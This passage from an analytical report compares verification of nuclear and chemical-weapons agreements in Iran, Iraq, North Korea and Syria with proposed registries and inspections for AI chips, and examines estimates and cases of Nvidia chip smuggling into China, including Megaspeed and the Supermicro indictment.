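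The agency could not be nearly as precise about centrifuges, because inspectors could count the machines installed in a declared plant but not those that Iran had made since 2021 and put elsewhere. Losing the figure for receipts from the stock balance used for chips would have the same effect, since a correct count in one building would no longer show how many chips the holder had altogether.

The agency also could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Inspectors could still check whether Iran's declarations were correct through routine visits to declared plants, but they had lost much of their ability to check whether the declarations were complete. These four years are the closest either case comes to an experiment with periodic inspections and narrower declarations.

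### Iran after June 2025

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, and inspectors returned to several undamaged facilities, including the Bushehr power station and a research reactor in Tehran. According to the Associated Press report *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, published by Castanet, Iran still refused access to the sites affected by the war. Iran ended the Cairo agreement in November.

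Another American and Israeli campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, halted inspections again. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in early June but then had no access to any plant for the rest of the next reporting period, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They visited Bushehr again in September. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for noncompliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

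As of its latest report, from 13 November 2026, the IAEA can confirm little beyond what Iran had in June 2025 and what inspectors have seen at Bushehr since. It can't establish the location of the 440.9 kilograms or of the 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium that Iran held in the same gaseous form, and it can't conclude that Iran has not diverted declared material. Seventeen months have passed since the attacks began, longer than even the roughly one-year conversion time for low-enriched uranium.

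Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly calls the problem a deficiency in international control, not evidence that Iran has diverted uranium. Some of the uranium may be under rubble. But losing track of it is serious, because the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that the uranium enriched to 60 per cent could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

Satellite images have supplied only a little of the missing information. In February 2026, the IAEA saw vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. It couldn't tell from the images what the vehicles carried, so it asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran did not let inspectors in. Similarly, American officials can see the outside of a Russian missile but can't count its warheads.

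Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but inspectors never checked the declaration. They were due to visit the next day, but the attacks began first. The plant is now on the IAEA's list of 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran, but the agency doesn't know whether it contains nuclear material or exactly where it is, so inspectors can't use the entry to find it.

### Why a gap is hard to repair

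The IAEA says its main loss in Iran is continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where items have been that lets inspectors connect a later check to an earlier one. Inspectors maintain this record between visits with cameras and seals. If they measure the uranium in a container, seal it and find the seal intact three months later, they don't have to measure the contents again. After 17 months without monitoring, inspectors can no longer rely on the earlier measurement to know what is inside.

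Suppose that inspectors return to Iran and find only 400 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The missing 40.9 kilograms, almost enough for a bomb by Grossi's estimate, could have leaked during the bombing, be buried in a tunnel or be in a secret workshop. Iran could explain the loss in a special report, which its safeguards agreement requires after events such as an attack. Inspectors would then have to search damaged buildings and check the explanation against old operating records.

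Even if inspectors found exactly 440.9 kilograms, they would still have to account for the less enriched uranium and the centrifuges. Iran could have removed part of the original stock and replaced it with uranium it enriched later, perhaps at a plant the inspectors had never visited. The gap in the centrifuge records may be harder to close than the gap in the uranium records because it is longer, dating from 2021.

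A chip registry would recover from a similar interruption more easily in one respect, because chips have serial numbers and uranium gas does not. An inspector who found the same 1,000 serial numbers after a year's absence would know that the chips were still there, but not where they had been in the meantime or what they had computed. In that year, 1,000 H100s could have completed about a dozen training runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

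### Few items, large and held by states

Verification in these cases had advantages that a chip regulator would lack. New START inspectors had 35 Russian sites to consider, and the IAEA has 22 declared facilities in Iran and one smaller location. Missile silos and enrichment plants are also large enough for satellites to watch, which is why American officials could still rule out a large violation of New START in 2024 without inspections or Russian data. A thousand chips fit in an ordinary building, so a regulator that lost its registry and its inspectors could not expect the same confidence from satellites.

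Because states held the weapons and nuclear material, everyone also knew who had stopped cooperating and when. Russia announced its suspension in February 2023, and Iran passed a law. Both had reasons for refusing that had little to do with hiding a particular item. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. These open refusals provide little evidence about how well inspections catch a holder who cheats in secret while continuing to cooperate, as a chip reseller would probably try to do.

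They also show only how confident officials were, not how often those officials were right. Nobody outside the Russian government has been able to establish how many warheads Russia deployed in 2024, so the State Department's suspicion that Russia slightly exceeded the limit may have been right or wrong. The IAEA won't know how accurate its June 2025 estimate of Iran's uranium still is until inspectors can measure the uranium again.

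## Undeclared weapons and facilities

The 200 chips that the firm hid in a second building are an example of why completeness is harder to verify than correctness. The argument has four steps:

1. A registry contains only what somebody has reported.
2. Routine inspectors visit the places on the registry and draw their samples from it.
3. Work at an unreported place leaves no trace at the reported ones.
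4. So routine inspections can't expose an unreported place, however many the inspectors make.

A treaty can let inspectors visit undeclared sites, but they still need to know where to look. Hidden work also sometimes leaves traces at declared sites, because a hidden programme may share fuel, equipment or staff with a declared one. Whether the two programmes shared these things made a large difference in Iraq, North Korea and Syria.

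### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq declared the nuclear material at its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked it. From the early 1980s Iraq also worked secretly on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors did not visit. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in the country. With help from intelligence and a defector, they uncovered the enrichment programme within months, after routine inspections had missed it for about nine years. Time magazine faulted the IAEA for not spotting the programme long before the war.

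Iraq became more open about its nuclear work after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected in 1995. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) conclude in *Securing Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* that full information about Iraq's violations emerged only as a result of war.

North Korea's initial report to the IAEA, dated 4 May 1992, stood for two months. It declared some plutonium and said that all of it came from reprocessing used reactor fuel once, in 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that North Korea's foreign minister had told American visitors the IAEA could see anything it liked, even facilities not on the list. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and waste at the declared reprocessing plant. The mix of plutonium isotopes in used fuel depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from one batch should match each other and the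 reactor's history.

By July, the plutonium and waste that North Korea had shown the IAEA did not match, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The IAEA could not tell from the analysis whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams, consistent with a laboratory experiment, or kilograms, possibly enough for a bomb.

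The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that North Korea had not listed and had planted trees to disguise. They were of a kind normally used to store nuclear waste. In September 1992, officials saw what appeared to be a one-storey building at one site, and later learned that it had another level underground. In February 1993, the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, its nearest equivalent to a challenge inspection, of both sites. North Korea refused because the sites were military and because the agency had used information from a third party. It announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in noncompliance.

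The board based this finding on North Korea's refusal to give access, not on the discovery of hidden plutonium. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

When North Korea unloaded its reactor in 1994, the IAEA had another chance to work out how much plutonium the country had made. Inspectors could have reconstructed the reactor's history by measuring selected fuel rods. The agency warned that it would lose this opportunity within days, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), but North Korea kept unloading the fuel.

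Inspectors of declared sites helped expose North Korea, since their measurements contradicted its account. They could detect the discrepancy because the declared plutonium and the waste carried a record of past reprocessing. Iraq's secret enrichment left no such record in the material inspectors checked.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The Express Tribune reported that inspectors visited 21 of the 23 declared sites and that Syria moved the equipment from the other two, which were too dangerous to visit, to places where inspectors could check it. Other countries then destroyed the declared chemicals. A witness told Canada's parliament that Canada, its main partners and the OPCW had compared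 the declaration with intelligence and judged it "pretty accurate", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

They were wrong. The UN Security Council had required Syria to give inspectors immediate access to any site they asked to see, but the inspectors did not know where the undeclared sites were, and they were working in a civil war. Trapp (2015), in *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*, adds that 16 years of routine inspections had left the OPCW with a culture unsuited to such a mission. Its staff had even helped Syrian officials prepare the declaration.

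In April 2014 the OPCW set up a team to look for gaps in Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* lists more than 70 interviews, 40 site visits and 160 samples. As a result of this work, Syria acknowledged another production facility, four more research facilities and several thousand more munitions.

Syria's own records showed that it had made more of some chemicals than it had declared, according to Al-Bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons*. The government once claimed to have used 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of mustard agent for research, which needs only tiny amounts. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out two sarin attacks in 2017. By 2020 it was clear that the government had either kept a hidden stock or started production again (Al-Bab, 2025).

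Bashar al-Assad's government amended its chemical weapons declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government handed over documents and let inspectors interview former weapons experts. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations. Some of the rockets were the type that killed people in Ghouta in 2013, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

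In June, Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to its declaration. Two months later it destroyed 42 of the declared bombs under OPCW supervision, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria's army is still investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo that the government had reported to the OPCW. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

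Inspectors therefore knew within a few years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they took more than 12 years to find this cache and did so only with the help of a new government. Samples and records are much more useful for proving that a declaration is incomplete than for locating what it omits.

These three countries are on the list only because somebody eventually exposed them. A state that hid its weapons successfully would look like one that had none, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that one might call their own case studies a skewed sample for the same reason.

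### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 in response to Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, its workshops for making centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if the building is on a site they are already inspecting. They may also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of nuclear material.

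Under the Additional Protocol, Iraq would have had to declare the buildings at Tuwaitha that it used for secret enrichment, and inspectors could have asked to enter them during a routine visit. The wider declarations also make it harder to lie consistently. A state hiding an enrichment plant must also hide the workshop that made the centrifuges, or explain where the centrifuges went. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Inspectors would also still need a lead to find a plant far from any declared site.

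### Why nobody asks for a challenge inspection

Challenge inspections are meant for cases where someone has a clue that weapons or facilities are undeclared. In 2013, OPCW inspectors inspected 229 declared industrial sites, and no member requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW (2014). No member is publicly known to have requested one since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The IAEA had the right to make special inspections from the early 1970s, but did not use it to look for undeclared material until the North Korean case.

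One likely reason is that an unsuccessful request is expensive. The requesting state has to reveal some of what it knows, and it makes a public accusation that may look false if the inspectors find nothing. Suppose that it gains $G$ if they find a violation and loses $L$ if they don't. If it believes with probability $\pi$ that the violation is there, and inspectors would find a real one with probability $q$, the request is worth making only if

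$$\pi q > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

If $G$ and $L$ are equal, the state needs more than a 50 per cent chance of success. If the 12 hours' notice lets a violator clear the building half the time, $q$ is at most 0.5, and even a government that is certain of the violation gains nothing on average by requesting an inspection. A government that is 80 per cent sure has at most a 40 per cent chance of success, so it will keep watching by satellite instead. The problem would be worse for chips, which a crew can remove from a small building overnight.

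The unused right to request an inspection may still deter violations, since a violator can't be sure that nobody will ever use it. The lack of requests doesn't show whether it does, because governments could have made none either because deterrence worked or because they were too timid. A chip treaty could give each member a few visits a year to undeclared buildings without having to state a suspicion, so that nobody would be embarrassed if an inspection found nothing.

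### Dividing visits between declared and suspected sites

Inspectors with a limited number of visits have to decide how many to spend away from the declared sites. As in Dresher's game, the best odds leave the violator indifferent, this time about where to cheat. Suppose that a successful violation is worth 10 to him at a declared plant, where he already has the equipment, but only 5 at a secret one, which he has to build and hide. If inspectors come, he gets nothing. They have one visit, and they visit site $i$ with probability $p_i$. If $v_i$ is what success there is worth, they should choose the odds so that

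$$v_i(1 - p_i) = c \quad \text{for every site}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

where $c$ is the violator's expected gain. The table gives the result for one declared plant and different numbers of suspected sites.

| Suspected sites | Chance of visiting the declared plant | Chance of visiting each suspected site | Violator's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 56% | 11% | 4.4 |
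| 100 | 50% | 0.5% | 4.98 |

If the inspectors always went to the declared plant, the violator would cheat elsewhere and get a payoff of 5. If they can visit only one of 100 suspected sites, roughly the number in Syria, the chance of a visit to any one site is so small that it barely reduces his gain. Narrowing the list from 100 sites to four helps far more than another visit would, and inspectors depend on intelligence, documents and witnesses to narrow it.

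Visits to declared plants are worthwhile even if they never find a violation, because they push the violator toward a secret site, which is slower and more expensive. If inspectors stopped visiting, he could gain 10 by cheating at the declared plants. The model also assumes that the secret site is on the inspectors' list. If it isn't, he gains 5 every time.

### Chips missing from the registry

A new chip registry would start out incomplete, because manufacturers have already sold millions of chips. Regulators would at least have one advantage over inspectors in Syria, whose main evidence of past production came from the government they were checking. The companies that made the chips also have records. If $P$ is the computing capacity that manufacturers have produced, $R$ the capacity that holders have registered and $D$ the capacity that officials have confirmed as destroyed, the unregistered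 capacity $M$ can't exceed

$$M \leq P - R - D$$

The implied world stock at the end of 2025 is about 22 million H100-equivalents. If holders registered 20 million and proved that 1 million were scrap, at most 1 million would be missing. The true figure would be lower, because some owners threw away broken chips before anyone required a certificate. The gap would include chips that smugglers had already taken abroad.

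If the production figure $P$ is uncertain by 5 per cent, the upper bound is uncertain by 1.1 million, which is more than the gap itself. Regulators would therefore need the manufacturers' sales ledgers instead of public estimates. With serial numbers from those ledgers, they could also ask the first buyer of each missing chip where it went.

Even an exact bound would leave room for violations. A million H100s could carry out about 1,000 training runs of $10^{24}$ FLOP at once, each taking a month. If 5 per cent of the chips fail each year, about 60 per cent will still work after ten years. Their share of the world's computing capacity will shrink faster as manufacturers sell new chips. That helps if the rule limits a holder's share, but not if it sets a fixed limit on the size of a training run, because 1,000 working old chips will still be able to break that limit.

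Chips made outside the registry are harder to bound, because $P$ covers only the factories that report. Analysts could use the equipment in a factory to estimate its maximum output, even if its country hasn't joined. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on a standard silicon wafer, so a production line that processes 10,000 wafers a month can make at most about 600,000 such chips a month. The real output could be far smaller if many chips fail their tests or the line mostly makes phone processors, so this bound is too loose to show whether a country is hiding anything.

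### Hidden data centres

Unregistered chips still need power. How much they need depends on the size of the forbidden run and how long the violator is willing to wait for it to finish. The table assumes H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed and drawing one megawatt per 1,000 chips.

| Forbidden training run | Chips and power to finish in 30 days | Chips and power to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
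| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 965 chips, 1 MW | 79 chips, 0.08 MW |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 9,600 chips, 10 MW | 790 chips, 0.8 MW |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 96,000 chips, 100 MW | 7,900 chips, 8 MW |
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | 965,000 chips, 1,000 MW | 79,000 chips, 80 MW |

A site that draws 100 megawatts needs large cooling equipment and either heavy power lines or its own generators. Analysts can see this equipment in satellite images, and the electricity company will know about the load if the site is on the grid. A cheat could easily hide a one-megawatt load, roughly what 800 American homes use, in an ordinary factory. Satellites and power records could therefore help to enforce a limit of $10^{26}$ or $10^{27}$ FLOP, but they would be nearly useless for a limit of $10^{24}$, and splitting the chips among several buildings would make detection even harder.

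Analysts also can't tell from a picture or an electricity bill what a building's computers are doing. A legal data centre, a cryptocurrency mine and a forbidden training cluster can look much alike from above. Unexplained electricity use is a reason to ask for a visit, but that request would face all the difficulties of challenge inspections.

Inspectors might do better by looking for traces at declared sites, as they did in North Korea. A company that has secretly trained a forbidden model will probably want to use it, and serving it to many customers takes a lot of chips. If inspectors of a registered data centre found a large model that no declared training run could have produced, they would know that somebody had trained it in secret, but not where. The method fails if the cheat runs the model only at an undeclared site, which is more likely for a military programme than for a company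 with customers.

### Six layers of verification

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six, which they call layers. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | What is unsolved or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work | Checking disguised software, and confirming that a chip matches its published design |
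| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Proving that a cluster did only the work its operator claims |
| Analog sensors | Verifiers compare measurements such as power use with the declared work | Spotting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | How many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Whether staff can lie without being caught |
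| National intelligence | Agencies use informers, hacking and intercepted signals | How well it works, and how other states can check the evidence |

They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. The case for several layers of verification is that a cheat has to get past all of them. If each of the six layers misses half of all violations and they fail independently, only $0.5^6$, or about 1.6 per cent, of violations escape all six.

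That figure is too optimistic for a hidden data centre. Taps and sensors can be attached only to hardware whose location is known, and logs on a chip are of little use if inspectors never find the chip. These layers could reveal a hidden site only indirectly, for example through a model with no declared training run. Direct evidence would have to come mostly from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each of those three sources independently misses half of all violations, 12.5 per cent of violations escape all three.

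But a state that controls its workers tightly weakens all three at once. Suppose its secrecy causes all three to miss the same quarter of violations, and each independently misses a third of the rest. Each still misses half overall, but the chance that all three miss the same violation rises to about 28 per cent.

Whistleblowing is also much more likely in a large project. If each person who knows the secret has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so that year is 87 per cent with 200 such people and 18 per cent with 20. The examples of Iraq and Syria are not encouraging. Kamel defected four years after inspectors had begun searching Iraq, and most of the Syrian experts whom the OPCW has interviewed since March 2025 could speak freely only because the government had fallen.

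In a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every problem they identified. But they expect that cheats could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist yet. Some older chips might need replacing because their security is too weak. States could start using the three layers that rely on people with much less preparation.

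The proposal is also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors enforcing a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would need to find hidden sites smaller than those the six layers are designed to catch.

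## What the smuggling of AI chips shows

No treaty limits AI chips yet, but the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. Its efforts to catch smugglers are the closest thing to a test of registries and inspections for chips. Most of the evidence consists of allegations that no court has ruled on.

### How officials check where chips go

An exporter needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security to ship the most powerful chips to China. Until November 2026, it could generally ship them to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without one. The Tom's Hardware article *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that the controls rely heavily on what buyers declare about the end use, and on resellers and customers obeying the rules afterwards. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors,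 server makers and cloud companies, so it often doesn't deal directly with the final owner.

Some sellers check on their customers after the sale. Nvidia asked the server makers Supermicro and Dell to audit buyers in Southeast Asia to confirm that the buyers still had their servers, according to a press report cited by Fortune (2025). Epoch AI quotes a report about a broker whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the site. The staff were checking that the equipment was properly installed, not whether the buyer was allowed to have it. Epoch AI counts this order as 2,400 smuggled chips, and its count leaves out attempts known to have failed.

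The government uses end-use checks, in which export-control officials visit to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and with the right user. The bureau made about 1,000 of these checks in 2021, covering all kinds of controlled goods. Fist and Grunewald thought that about 460 random checks a year would be enough for chips in 2023, but each of those checks would start with a serial number from a registry.

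Officials had no general registry of exported chips during the years of smuggling described here. In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators had to ask Nvidia for its sales records to find out how many chips one company had bought, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. Officials should therefore learn more about some holders than before, but these conditions cover much less than a registry in which every holder must enter every chip.

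### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China. Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centres abroad, which American rules generally allowed at the time.

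For one of the two methods behind the estimate, Epoch AI collected public allegations from 2024 and 2025 that chips had been diverted from legitimate channels. These allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 | Press reports |
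| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Nine smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 27,000 | Court cases and press reports |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about nine tenths of the total. The 1,776 chips in the Hao Global case, the only figure that Epoch AI links to a plea deal, make up less than 1 per cent of the total.

Epoch AI then adjusts the total downwards, because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some of the chips may never have reached China. It also adjusts upwards for smuggling that nobody has noticed. A rough version of the calculation takes the middle of its range for each of the two big cases, which means three quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed ones. Together with the smaller cases, that leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If 80 per cent of what the reports allege is accurate and 25 per cent of smuggling comes to light,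 the estimate is

$$\frac{190{,}000 \times 0.8}{0.25} \approx 610{,}000$$

The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 for this method.

The 25 per cent detection rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based it partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can learn about his earlier shipments. The main text of the estimate gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60. In the rough calculation, a rate of 10 per cent would give 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and 80 per cent would give 190,000.

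The result also depends on whether Megaspeed diverted chips, which it denies. If it diverted none, the rough calculation gives about 430,000 instead of 610,000.

The other method starts with the number of dealers in China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal and dealers can look for customers fairly openly. Newspapers found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an estimate for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. For example, 75 dealers each selling 1,500 chips a year would sell 112,500 in total. If dealers handle 82 per cent of the trade, about 137,000 chips are smuggled a year.

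Sales per dealer are the weakest part of this calculation because they usually range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The two results agree, but their intervals are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. The combined interval is narrower than either because Epoch AI averages random draws from both models. The narrower interval is justified only to the extent that the two models' errors are independent.

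In 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000, but it takes its dealer model and several inputs from Grunewald and Fist, so it does not independently confirm their estimate.

The assumed detection rate can also be used to estimate how large penalties would have to be. One batch of about 2,000 chips on Epoch AI's list was worth about 50 million dollars at the manufacturer's price and sold for 103 million, a gain of about 53 million. If a quarter of such deals are detected and every exposed dealer is punished, the penalty has to be more than three times the gain, or about 160 million dollars, to make the deal unprofitable on average.

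Public records alone reveal only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips among purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. The total was roughly $15 million, compared with $2.5 billion in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, so it would have missed any that smugglers labelled as something else.

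### Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business in 2023, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It became Nvidia's largest customer in the region, and its customers include the Chinese company Alibaba. Megaspeed could legally rent chips to Chinese firms if the chips were located outside China, so investigators wanted to know whether any had gone to China.

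The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. That September, an official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times article. Some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes, which worried American officials because the company could easily have shipped it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

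The best evidence came from comparing records with a physical count. Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, worth at least 4.6 billion dollars, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia's staff visited 12 data centres in three countries and catalogued Megaspeed equipment equivalent to some 86,000 chips, as a Bloomberg article quoted by Epoch AI reports. Put into the stock balance, the figures are

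$$136{,}000\ \text{imported} - 86{,}000\ \text{catalogued} = 50{,}000\ \text{unexplained}$$

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg found a gap by comparing Nvidia's count with the trade records, neither of which is suspicious by itself.

When reporters asked about the gap, Nvidia said it had checked additional warehouses containing the missing hardware. It would not say how many chips it had found there, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

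Timing could explain part of the gap. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. If the total of 136,000 includes these chips, and they arrived after Nvidia's staff had finished counting, they would account for about a third of the gap, leaving about 32,000 chips unexplained.

The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Crypto News Navigator, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that more than half of the imports were Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300, but that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them. If so, fewer than 68,000 of the imported chips were older models, so a count of 86,000 should have included at least 18,000 Blackwells. Nvidia's staff may have known about some of the equipment in its inventory only from paperwork, or Megaspeed may have bought older chips that don't appear in the customs data.

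The November shipment is also odd because Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, though it says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacements (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the ban, either from other companies or from Nvidia itself. A manufacturer's ban is of limited use if the customer can still buy from resellers.

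Megaspeed denies diverting chips. It says that inspections by the American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. This may be true, but finding no violations is weak evidence if the inspectors didn't have a complete list of what they should find. Nvidia's staff found nothing wrong at the sites they visited, yet they counted 50,000 fewer chips than had been imported.

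### The state of the Megaspeed inquiries

American and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments' joint statement of November 2026 announced no charges against the company, as The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out.

Later that month, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. Anyone sending them goods covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the listing refers to a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred.

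Singapore's home affairs ministry says it is still investigating Megaspeed and six individuals, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). But Megaspeed says Singapore's inquiry into alleged diversion ended with no action against it.

Malaysia is checking for chips that left the country, the part of the stock balance that Bloomberg could not see. Megaspeed's subsidiary could import chips without a permit, but since July 2025 it has needed one to export high-performance American chips. The trade ministry says it never issued the company such a permit and is checking customs data for re-exports, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. If the data show that the subsidiary exported those chips after the permit rule began, the export was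 unauthorised. However, a smuggler would probably not have declared the chips to customs, so finding no exports in the data would be only weak evidence that there were none.

Reuters has since obtained 110 contracts, orders and financing agreements for Nvidia equipment worth 13.3 billion dollars, almost three times the value of the recorded imports. Contracts can cover equipment that never arrives, and Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* notes that the documents don't prove that anyone illegally moved equipment to China.

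### A serial number in Shanghai

Berlinski's *The Serial Number* recounts how, in November 2026, Bloomberg traced a rack of restricted Nvidia equipment to a data centre in Shanghai. A local company had offered the rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a $14 million bank loan and put its serial number on the application. The bank's paperwork went to Chinese regulators, where the reporters found it.

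The reporters looked the number up in a public warranty database, which led them to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. They could not tell from this who had bought the rack from Gigabyte or how it had reached Shanghai. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026) adds that Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted hardware to the site, and that the American government may have authorised the shipment.

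With a registry, investigators could have traced the rack to its last registered owner. But they would still have needed luck to find the rack, as with the Ukrainian weapons on the captured ship.

### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged people at Supermicro, one of the two server makers that Nvidia had reportedly asked to audit their customers. They accuse the defendants of diverting Nvidia-equipped servers worth 2.5 billion dollars through a Southeast Asian firm that the indictment calls Company-1. The indictment alleges that brokers then sent most of them to China. It gives an explicit figure only for the servers that allegedly reached China in April and May 2025, which were worth 510 million dollars.

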